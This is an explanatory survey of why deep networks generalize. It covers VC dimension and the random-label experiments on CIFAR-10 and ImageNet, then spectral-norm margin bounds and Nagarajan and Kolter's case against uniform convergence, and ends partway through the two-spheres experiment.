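# Why deep networks generalize: a record of replaced theories and what it means for AI alignment

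## What a theory of generalization has to explain

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that tells cats from trucks, an engineer sets up a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights). A computer then adjusts those numbers until the function gives the right answers on a collection of labeled pictures. The result is useful only if the function also gives right answers on pictures outside the collection, an ability researchers call generalization. Large networks generalize well, and theorists still disagree about why.

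### Training, test error and the surprise

Four ingredients fix what happens in training, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*: the architecture (the form of the function), the data, the task and the learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The usual learning rule is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. It starts from random weights, takes a random batch of examples, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss on that batch, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

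θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the step size. Training repeats the step many thousands of times. A researcher can record every weight at every step, but Simon and colleagues argue that theory is hard because the ingredients interact in complex ways.

Training error is the share of wrong answers on the examples used for training, and test error is the share on examples held back from training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) measured both for several networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The figures below come from runs without weight decay or data augmentation, two common ways to reduce overfitting.

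| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.51% |

Every network in the table is overparameterized, meaning it has more parameters than training examples, in these cases over twenty times more. Classical statistics gave a clear reason to expect such networks to generalize poorly. A system with more unknowns than equations usually has a solution whatever numbers are on the right-hand side, so a perfect fit is no evidence of having found a pattern. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for networks. They showed that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any assignment of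 values to n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is just over 100,000 weights. Networks of the usual kind can fit even randomly assigned labels.

Textbooks therefore advised choosing a model of middling size. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes the reasoning: a class of models that is too small misses real structure (underfitting), and one that is too large picks up accidental patterns in the sample (overfitting). The paper quotes a standard textbook, which says that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly."

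A network that only memorized its training images would do no better on CIFAR-10's test images than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. All four networks did better. A theory also has to explain why their test accuracies differ. The fully connected network with three hidden layers and the small Inception network have about the same number of parameters, and both fit the training data perfectly, so neither parameter count nor training error can account for the 33-percentage-point gap between their test accuracies.

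### The question stated formally

Suppose that examples (x, y), each an input with its correct label, come independently from one probability distribution D. For a model h and a loss ℓ, define:

- expected loss: L(h) = the average of ℓ(h(x), y) over all examples that D could produce
- empirical loss: L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), the average over the n training examples
- generalization gap: L(h) − L̂(h)

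If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L(h) is the probability of an error on a new example. The Inception network has an empirical loss of 0 and an expected loss of about 0.14, so its gap is also about 0.14. Under this loss, the gap equals the expected loss for any model that interpolates, meaning that it fits the training data exactly, including the noise.

If the model were fixed in advance, there would be little to explain, because its empirical loss would be an average of n independent draws, which differs from its true mean by an amount of order 1/√n. Training breaks this independence because SGD uses the same n examples to choose h. The class it searches also contains many models that fit those examples by accident.

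Held-out data restores the independence, and 10,000 test images are enough to measure one network's error to within about a percentage point. This is an excellent measurement, but *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) calls it "essentially silent" as a theory, because the number depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data and doesn't apply to any other network. The paper places theories that consider only the size of the model class at the opposite extreme. Those theories wrongly predict what happens when a network becomes wider or deeper. A satisfactory theory has to lie somewhere between these extremes.

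Researchers disagree about what a theory of generalization should deliver. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) sets out seven desiderata, including that predictions should track differences between architectures and between optimization algorithms, and that a bound should rest on a theorem whose assumptions hold where people apply it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) treats a tight guarantee for practical problems as out of reach for now and asks for qualitative agreement instead. Such a theory must explain why the same setup generalizes on real data but memorizes random data, and why error falls as networks grow wider. It should also apply to networks as gradient descent produces them, and the gap it predicts should shrink as training data grows. Dziugaite and colleagues point to leading bounds that fail even this last requirement, because they grow with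 the training set while the real error falls.

### Four kinds of explanation

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "explanation," which covers several different products in this literature.

One aim is to prove a guarantee that, with high probability over the draw of the training set, the expected loss is at most the empirical loss plus a complexity term. The guarantee is true if its assumptions hold, but it may still be vacuous, as a bound of 300% on the error rate would be. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) contrasts this aim with that of ordinary science, where a good theory is simple and risks being wrong. A loose upper bound runs very little risk of being wrong. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proposes a weaker standard, under which a bound that is far too large can still be informative if it rises and falls in parallel with the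 actual gap between expected and empirical loss.

A predictor is a quantity, computed from a trained network or its training run, that ranks networks by test error. It needs no theorem behind it. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, use "bound" and "measure" interchangeably because they see the difference as mainly whether a formal guarantee is attached. Only experiments can test a predictor. Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 candidates on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments across two image datasets, checking whether each candidate correctly predicted the direction of change in the gap. Several did well on average, but every candidate consistently predicted the wrong direction under some change to the experimental setup, so none beat a coin flip in the worst case. Whether the worst case is the right test is debatable. Earlier work had averaged the results, but Dziugaite and colleagues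 argue that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part.

A mechanism is an account of why training ends at certain solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. This preference for certain solutions is called inductive bias. Every learning method has an inductive bias, which helps only if it suits the problem. For example, Belkin and colleagues argue that a preference for smooth functions suits many real datasets.

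Finally, there are solvable idealizations, which are simplified versions of a network whose mathematics can be worked out completely. Simon and colleagues compare them with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and which describes real gases well. But an idealization can also leave out something important. In one much-studied limit of infinitely wide networks, the equations of training can be solved exactly, but the network's internal features stay fixed during training, whereas in practical networks they change.

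### Success at one is not success at another

Even a model with two weights can fit its training data perfectly in ways that lead to different predictions on new inputs. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example is x = (2, 1) with y = 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit this example perfectly, including (w₁, w₂) = (2, 1) and (w₁, w₂) = (0, 5). On the new input x = (0, 1), the first pair of weights predicts 1 and the second predicts 5.

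Suppose we train by gradient descent from w = (0, 0) on half the squared error. The gradient is always the prediction error times x, so every step moves the weights along the direction (2, 1). With a step size of 0.1, they go to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), and so on toward (2, 1), halving the remaining distance each time. They can never reach (0, 5). Of all perfect fits, (2, 1) also has the smallest norm, the length of the weight vector, because any other perfect fit adds a component at right angles to the data, which lengthens the vector. The same argument works for n examples and any larger number of weights, so the mechanism is fully understood in this idealized case.

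A smaller norm does not predict better generalization. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm solution for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in a form that uses only the similarities between pairs of images. Without regularization, the test error was 1.2% and the norm was about 220. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform and solved again, test error fell to 0.6% even though the norm rose to 390.

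A quantity can also appear in a valid guarantee without being the cause of low error. Dziugaite and colleagues consider a linear classifier that answers "yes" or "no" according to the sign of its output. Training finds the smallest weights that separate the two classes with a fixed margin, and a valid bound on the classifier's error grows in proportion to the norm of those weights. Dividing all the weights by ten after training changes no signs, so the error stays the same. The formula now gives a tenth of its former value, but it is no longer guaranteed to bound the error. The norm resulted from the data and the training method together and did not cause the low error.

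### New data from the same source, and data from elsewhere

Everything so far concerns fresh examples from D, the distribution that supplied the training data. A small gap on D guarantees nothing about out-of-distribution behaviour, which is what a model does on inputs unlike those examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes held-out testing as a contract that covers only future data from the training distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that a cow detector trained and tested on cows in grassy fields can pass its test by relying on the grass, and then miss a cow on sand.

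The difference can be very large. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained a hundred copies of the language model BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On held-out examples from the same source, all hundred scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

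But performance on data from the same source is often good evidence about performance under nearby shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that, across many image datasets and models, accuracy on the original distribution is strongly correlated with accuracy on a shifted one. It also lists exceptions, the clearest being images altered by an adversary, on which ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers score between 0 and 10%. The theorems in this field do not establish this relationship. They assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, which the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak told Communications of the ACM is already a generous assumption for real datasets.

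Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, care about generalization because most of their techniques work by shaping the training data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently and behave differently in new situations. The network that training produces then depends on inductive bias, and arguments that predict which one it will be borrow from theories of generalization.

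### What it means for a theory to be replaced

Explanations in this field have lost their standing in four ways, and "replaced" covers all of them.

A result refutes a theory when it contradicts one of the theory's claims. The MNIST calculation refutes the idea that a smaller norm always means a lower test error.

A theory is restricted when it remains true but either applies only in a regime that excludes the networks people use or is too coarse to describe them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts VC theory in this category. VC theory is the classical approach that bounds the generalization gap by how many labelings a class of models can produce. According to the book, this worst-case counting cannot explain why training picks some interpolating solutions over others.

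A later theory absorbs an earlier one when it contains the earlier one as a special case. In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) claim to absorb the solvable infinite-width limit, where features are fixed, by recovering it from equations that also allow features to change. The paper dates from May 2026, so the claim is not yet settled.

The last possibility is that researchers abandon an explanation although nobody has shown it to be false. Attempts to characterize a general bias of networks toward smoother solutions could end this way. Roi Livni of Tel Aviv University told Communications of the ACM that such attempts had failed so far, and that more searching might turn up such a bias or there might be none to find.

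A verdict of this kind applies only to one use of an idea. The minimum-norm account has failed as a general predictor of test error, but it is still a theorem about how gradient descent behaves on linear models.

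## VC dimension and the random-label experiment

The classical explanation of generalization is that a model does well on new data if it comes from a class of models too small to fit accidental patterns. Statistical learning theory formalizes this with theorems that bound the error rate using the class's capacity, meaning how many different labelings its members can produce. For the networks in use by 2016, these bounds were above 100% and therefore uninformative. Zhang and colleagues then ran a simple experiment which implies that no better estimate of capacity could make the bounds useful.

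### Shattering and VC dimension

Take a class H of classifiers that answer yes or no, and a set of m inputs. H shatters the set if, for each of the 2^m possible ways to label the inputs, some classifier in H produces that labeling. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who published the theory in 1971.

Rules of the form "yes if x > t" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points, no threshold gives yes for the smaller and no for the larger. Straight lines in the plane can shatter three points, but never four. In both cases the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters. But the rule "yes if sin(θx) > 0" has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension, because a large θ makes the wave oscillate fast enough to fit any labeling of suitably spaced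 points.

Modern networks mostly consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a ReLU network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order W·L·log W, and that some networks come close to this limit. These networks store the labels in the binary digits of their weights and use later layers to read them. SGD is unlikely to find such weights, but VC dimension depends on all the functions a network can compute, including those that training is unlikely to reach.

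### From capacity to a guarantee

For one classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits the chance that the training error is misleading:

P(|L(h) − L̂(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

If the class contains N classifiers, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading training error is at most N times as large. Setting that chance to δ and solving for ε gives a statement about the whole class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

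|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

This is called uniform convergence. Training and test error are close for every model in the class at once, so it doesn't matter how training chooses among them. The right-hand side is small for finite classes. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 1.0 percentage point for a thousand classifiers and 1.3 points for a million.

A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so N is useless. The way around this is to compare the training sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Only 2n inputs then matter, and two classifiers that agree on all of them count as one. A class that could label these inputs in every possible way would still count as 2^(2n) classifiers. But Sauer's lemma, a result in combinatorics, limits a class of VC dimension d to at most (2en/d)^d labelings once 2n is larger than d, and the logarithm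 of this number grows much more slowly than n. It takes the place of ln N. A sharper version of the argument removes a leftover logarithm and gives, for some constant C,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The guarantee therefore depends on the ratio of capacity to sample size, and it holds for every distribution the data might come from.

Rademacher complexity is a more flexible measure, because it uses the actual training inputs. Let the classifiers answer +1 or −1, and give each training input xᵢ a random label σᵢ by flipping a fair coin. Then

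R̂ₙ(H) = average over coin flips of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The sum measures how well the best classifier in the class agrees with pure noise. If the best classifier typically matches 60% of the coin flips, the complexity is 0.2, and if some classifier can always match all of them, it is 1. The corresponding guarantee is

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + R̂ₙ(H) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

### What the bound gives for CIFAR-10

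The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. As a rough figure, count one unit of capacity per weight. This is generous to the theory, since the limit for ReLU networks is higher by a factor of L·log W. Leaving out the constant, the capacity term is

√(1,649,402 / 50,000) ≈ 5.7

The training error is zero, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 570%. Reducing the capacity term to 0.1 would take about 165 million images. For the fully connected network with three hidden layers, the full expression W·L·log W is about 100 million and the capacity term is about 45.

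VC dimension covers only yes-or-no classification, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so it applies only to simplified versions of the task, such as telling one class from the rest. The Natarajan dimension generalizes it to many classes. The error bound also shrinks faster with n when some model in the model class makes no errors. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives this faster rate as capacity divided by n, without the square root. That helps only when the ratio is below 1, and here it is about 33. The paper concludes that neither dimension characterizes how deep networks generalize.

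Tighter estimates of capacity would not be enough to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues give a short proof that a two-layer ReLU network can fit any labels on n inputs. They project the inputs onto a line so that each lands at a different point, and number them from left to right. The network has n hidden units, and the jth unit switches on just before the jth point. The output for the first input depends only on the first unit, so that unit's outgoing weight can be set to give the desired label. The second input activates only the first two units, so the second weight can correct for the first unit's contribution, and so on for the remaining inputs. Such a network shatters the training set, so its VC dimension is at least n and the ratio of capacity to sample size cannot fall below 1.

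A defender of the classical theory could still answer that this construction is artificial. If SGD reached only a small, well-behaved part of the class, that part's capacity might be low enough for a useful guarantee.

### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether SGD stays within such a part. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane," and trained the same networks with the same settings. There was no longer any relationship between images and labels to learn, and they expected training to fail or slow substantially.

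| Network on CIFAR-10, no regularization | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 9.78% | 14 points | 90 points |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 100% | 10.12% | 18 points | 90 points |
| Small AlexNet | 99.82% | 9.86% | 24 points | 90 points |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 10.48% | 48 points | 90 points |
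| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 99.34% | 10.61% | 49 points | 89 points |

(Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training.) All five networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and their test accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

In separate experiments, Zhang and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, rearranged the pixels of each image differently, and replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The Inception network fitted the training set in every case. It began to fit the noise images sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of dogs do.

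In further runs, only a fraction of the labels were random. The networks still reached zero training error, and test error rose steadily with that fraction, up to the 90% expected from guessing. So the same network can learn the remaining pattern while memorizing the corrupted labels. This is hard to reconcile with the textbook view that fitting noise ruins a model.

The larger test used ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, and a network called Inception V3. Guessing gives 0.1% accuracy here.

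| Labels | Regularization | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Data augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| True | Data augmentation only | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| True | None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Random | None | 95.20% | 0.11% |
| Random | Dropout, weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |
| Random | Weight decay only | 87.81% | 0.12% |

Zhang and colleagues reached 95.2% without retuning the training settings for random labels, and they think some retuning might have brought it to 100%.

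### Regularization does not fill the gap

Regularization was the obvious candidate for what limits a large network's effective capacity. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout zeroes random parts of a layer during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. In the classical account, these methods confine training to a smaller subclass of the functions the network can represent, and the theory applies to that subclass.

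The ImageNet runs count against this account. With dropout and weight decay, the network still memorized 91% of the random labels, so these methods do not confine it to a class too small for memorization. With all regularization off, it still classified 60% of new images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network scored 89.05% on the test set with data augmentation and weight decay and 85.75% without them. That 3.3-point difference is a tenth of the 33-point gap between the Inception network and the fully connected network with three hidden layers.

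The one exception was the small AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random labels, so explicit regularization can sometimes prevent memorization. Regularization also matters in practice, since it raised ImageNet accuracy by 18 points. Zhang and colleagues claim only that regularization is neither necessary for generalization nor enough by itself to explain it.

### Why a measure of the class must fail

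Suppose someone proves a new theorem of the classical form: for any data distribution, with high probability, every network h in the class satisfies L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + K. The term K may depend on the architecture, the number of examples and even the images, but not on the labels. The experiment puts a floor under K:

1. The theorem covers every distribution, including one that assigns labels at random.
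2. On random labels, the small Inception network had a training error of 0 and a test error of 0.90. Unless the sample was a very unlucky one, K is at least 0.90.
3. The run with true labels used the same architecture, the same number of examples and the same images, so K is the same.
4. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee an error rate below 90% on the true labels, where the measured rate was 14%.

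No refinement of the capacity estimate can avoid this, because the argument doesn't depend on the formula for K. Rademacher complexity fails especially directly because it measures how well the class fits random labels, which is nearly what the experiment measured. For the yes-or-no version of the task, Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to its maximum of 1.

The same argument also refutes the defense based on SGD. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) informally defines effective capacity as the size of the set of models the training procedure can reach. But SGD, with unchanged settings, also reached the networks that memorized random labels, so any set of reachable models fixed without regard to the labels must include them.

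The random-label argument also applies to uniform stability, which is a property of the training algorithm rather than the hypothesis class. An algorithm is uniformly stable if swapping one training example never changes the loss on any input by more than a fixed amount β, and the average generalization gap is then at most β. Since this has to hold for every dataset, β must be large enough to cover the 90-point gap on random labels. An earlier stability analysis of SGD by Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer had given useful bounds only for training runs that pass over the data a few times.

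The 2021 paper turns the experiment into a general test, which compares the value of a proposed measure for a network trained on real labels with its value for one trained on random labels. If the values are the same, the measure cannot explain generalization, because only the network trained on real labels generalizes. If they differ, that is much weaker evidence in the measure's favor. Even the number of training steps needed to fit the data differs, since random labels take somewhat longer.

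*Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) concludes from the random-label experiment that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about performance on new data. This is true of training accuracy alone, but the learned weights depend on the labels and may hold the missing information.

### Where the classical theory still holds

The random-label experiment refutes the VC explanation of why deep networks generalize, but it doesn't contradict the theorems of VC theory. For yes-or-no classification, a class is still learnable from a limited number of examples, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The guarantee is also informative when the class is small. A linear classifier with ten inputs and a constant term has a VC dimension of 11, and with 50,000 examples the capacity term is about 0.015 before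 constants.

Uniform convergence over a finite class also justifies comparing many networks on one test set. If researchers fix a thousand trained networks before looking at 10,000 test images, then with 95% probability all thousand measured error rates are within 2.3 percentage points of the true ones. This margin doesn't depend on the size of the networks.

VC dimension is still used to measure what networks can represent. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues showed that depth adds expressive power, since for a fixed number of weights the maximum VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. *A general approximation lower bound in Lᵖ norm* (2022) uses such results to prove limits on how well networks can approximate functions. If a network could closely approximate every function in a rich enough family, it could shatter more points than its VC dimension allows.

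Some theorists still expect uniform convergence to explain part of generalization. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) accepts that it cannot be applied directly to networks that fit their training data perfectly. The survey conjectures that such a network is the sum of a simple component, which makes the predictions and is covered by the classical theory, and a complex component, which fits the noise and barely affects predictions on new inputs.

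### Alternatives that were already known

The failure of VC bounds was already known in 2016. Twenty years earlier, Peter Bartlett had observed in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* that they "seem loose" because networks often succeed with far fewer examples than weights. Textbooks also already covered non-uniform learning theory, to which the random-label argument does not apply. The theorist divides the class into subclasses of increasing capacity before seeing the data, and the penalty for a learned model depends on the subclass it falls in. A network that has memorized random labels can then incur a larger penalty than one trained on real labels. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues on such grounds that generalization never needed rethinking. But the usefulness of a non-uniform bound depends on how the subclasses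 are ordered, and Zhang and colleagues knew of no precise measure that ranked these enormous networks as simple.

Bartlett had proposed one candidate, the size of the weights. His argument replaces VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which counts a labeling only if the network can produce it by a clear margin, with outputs well away from the decision boundary. A network with small weights can produce few labelings that way, however many units it has. For a two-layer network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at a fixed maximum, suppose that the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most A. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, proved that with p inputs and n examples, the error rate exceeds an estimate based on the training data by at most about

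A³ √((ln p) / n)

The expression does not include the number of weights. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs and 50,000 examples, and leaving out constants and some logarithms, it equals 0.10 for A = 2 but 1.6 for A = 5, so the result explains generalization only if trained networks have very small weights. The result also does not cover ReLU networks, and Zhang and colleagues judged that the extensions to other measures of weight size, available by 2016, did not seem to explain their results either.

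## Bounds based on weight norms and margins

The random-label argument defeats any guarantee whose complexity term does not depend on the labels, so between 2015 and 2019 theorists tried to compute the term from the trained network's weights. If memorizing noise takes larger weights than learning a real pattern, such a term can be small for real labels and large for random ones. The new bounds separated the two cases but were still vacuous. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) then showed that these bounds can get worse as the training set grows, and that the proof method behind them can fail completely.

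### Margins and spectral norms

A classifier outputs one number for each class and picks the class with the largest number. Its margin on a labeled example is the output for the correct class minus the largest of the other outputs. If the outputs are 7 for "cat," 4 for "dog" and less than 4 for every other class, the margin is 3 if the picture shows a cat and −3 if it shows a dog.

Margins had already explained the success of simpler methods. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Dziugaite and colleagues consider one that generalizes equally well as the number of input features grows. VC dimension grows with the number of features, so it cannot explain this, but a bound based on the width of the gap relative to the size of the inputs can, because it does not include the number of features.

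Multiplying a deep network's last-layer weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out that a bound that depended only on the raw margin would therefore be invalid. The margin has to be compared with the overall scale of the network.

The spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, provides that scale. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has a spectral norm of 3. ReLU units never increase the distance between two signals, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes.

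### The bound and its factors

The best-known result of this kind comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a small term for unlucky samples, it guarantees with high probability that every network and every threshold γ > 0 satisfy

error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + B·S·T / (γ√n)

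The factors are:

- γ, the margin threshold. A higher threshold shrinks the second term, but more training examples then fall below it and count as errors.
- B, the typical length of an input vector.
- S = s₁·s₂·…·s_L, the product of the spectral norms of the L layers.
- T = [Σ (dᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3)]^(3/2), a correction for how far the weights are from a reference network chosen in advance. Here dᵢ adds up, over the units of layer i, the distance between each unit's incoming weights and its reference weights. The reference can be zero, or the identity map for networks whose layers make small changes to their input.
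- n, the number of training examples.

The bound depends on the network's width only through a logarithm, and the number of weights does not appear in it. The bound also avoids the scaling problem. With a reference of zero, multiplying a layer by ten multiplies both S and the margins by ten, so the two changes cancel.

The proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list of representatives, chosen so that every network has a close match on the list. A small mismatch in an early layer grows by at most a factor of sᵢ at each later layer, which produces the product S. When margins are large, a rough match is enough to preserve the classification, so the list can be shorter. But S can grow quickly with depth, which weakens the bound. Five layers with a spectral norm of 2 give S = 32, and ten give 1,024.

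Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues derived a similar bound using a PAC-Bayes argument, a technique that a later section explains. Their bound has the same product S but measures the distance from the reference differently. Bartlett and colleagues show that it never improves on their own bound. In 2015, Neyshabur and colleagues had also proposed the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along each path from an input to an output into one number. Scaling one layer up and the next one down by the same factor changes neither the path norm nor the network's function.

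### Real labels against random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet without regularization on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error, while the ordinary length of the weight vector did not. The product kept growing after the gap had leveled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth.

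They then divided every training example's margin by the scale from their theorem and compared the distributions. Before this normalization, the margins for true and random labels looked much alike. Afterwards, the random-label margins were clearly smaller. MNIST, an easy dataset, had far larger margins than CIFAR-10, but randomizing the MNIST labels made its margins smaller than CIFAR-10's.

The measure therefore passes the test that Zhang and colleagues later recommended, but it already seemed coarse. By this measure, CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of photographs into 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, although random labels have no pattern to learn. The theorem also doesn't explain why SGD would find networks with large normalized margins, which Bartlett and colleagues list as an open problem.

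### More data, worse bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter tested on MNIST whether the bounds shrink as fast as the real error when the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on training sets of different sizes, using SGD with a batch size of 1. They stopped every run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, then measured how the bounds and the real error changed with the training set size n.

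| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 | falls by a factor of 2.7 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least n^0.4 | rises by a factor of at least 2.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | n | rises by a factor of 10 |
| Bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues | at least n^0.68 | rise by a factor of at least 4.8 |

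When theorists replaced the parameter count with norms, they removed one source of looseness but introduced another. Although the formula has √n in the denominator, the norms in the numerator grow faster than √n, so the bound increases with the number of training examples, n. The older VC bounds fall as 1/√n.

Nagarajan and Kolter found that raising the threshold γ did not remove the growth. A better reference point would not help either, because two networks that started from the same weights and trained on different samples also ended up farther apart as n increased. Larger batches improved the bounds' behavior, so the exponents are specific to this setting. Even so, a theory of generalization should hold for small batches when the networks trained with them generalize well.

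### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

The proofs of the bounds above all use uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a simple problem in which no bound of this type can explain generalization.

Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is a random Gaussian vector with D dimensions, where D is much larger than n, and its squared length is close to 32. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label:

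- signal weights: 2n·u
- noise weights: Σ yᵢ · (noise of example i)

The classifier is right when its output times the true label is positive. The signal contributes 2n·u · 2u = 4 to this product on every input. The noise contribution depends on the input. For n = 1,000 and D = 10 million, the arithmetic gives:

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | around 0, typically within 0.3 | about 4 |
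| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise in a new example is almost at right angles to the noise weights, so it barely affects the output. The noise weights are a sum that includes each training example's own noise, and the dot product of that noise with itself is its squared length, 32. The classifier is therefore right on the training set S and on practically all new data. But it is wrong on every example in S′, the copy of S with all the noise vectors reversed.

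Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so S′ is exactly as likely to occur as S. This symmetry makes every uniform convergence bound vacuous:

1. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may ignore a fraction δ of all possible training sets. On each remaining set, it must cover the difference between test error and error on that set, for every classifier in the class.
2. Make the class as small as possible by keeping only the classifiers that training produces from the remaining sets. This gives the tightest bound that uniform convergence allows.
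3. Let δ be at most 1/4. Ignoring that fraction removes either S or its mirror image S′ for at most half of all training sets, so for at least half, both remain.
4. Pick such an S, one whose classifier behaves as in the table. The classifier belongs to the class, its test error is close to 0, and its error on S′ is 100%. The bound must cover that difference, so it is close to 100%.

Here, even a class made up entirely of classifiers with tiny test error gives a vacuous bound, so theorists can't tighten the bound in the usual way, by excluding models that training would never select. Letting the bound take a different value for each classifier, as the spectral-norm bounds do, doesn't help either.

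The construction also reproduces the behavior seen on MNIST. The standard norm-based bound for linear classifiers is proportional to B‖w‖/(γ√n), where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. In this example ‖w‖ is about 6√n, so n cancels and, ignoring constant factors, the bound stays near 0.94 however much data there is.

Existing techniques bound the difference between error on the sample and error on new data in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter argue in an appendix that this includes PAC-Bayes bounds. They agree that their theorem would not apply to a one-sided bound. Such a bound could ignore the difference in step 4, where the classifier does badly on S′ and well on new data, because a guarantee only has to rule out the opposite. Setting the noise weights to zero would give a classifier with a good bound, but that bound would not apply to the original classifier.

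### Two spheres

The linear example has noise dimensions built into it, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a network trained in the ordinary way. Their data came from two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with one class spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, stopping when 99% of the points had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training points.

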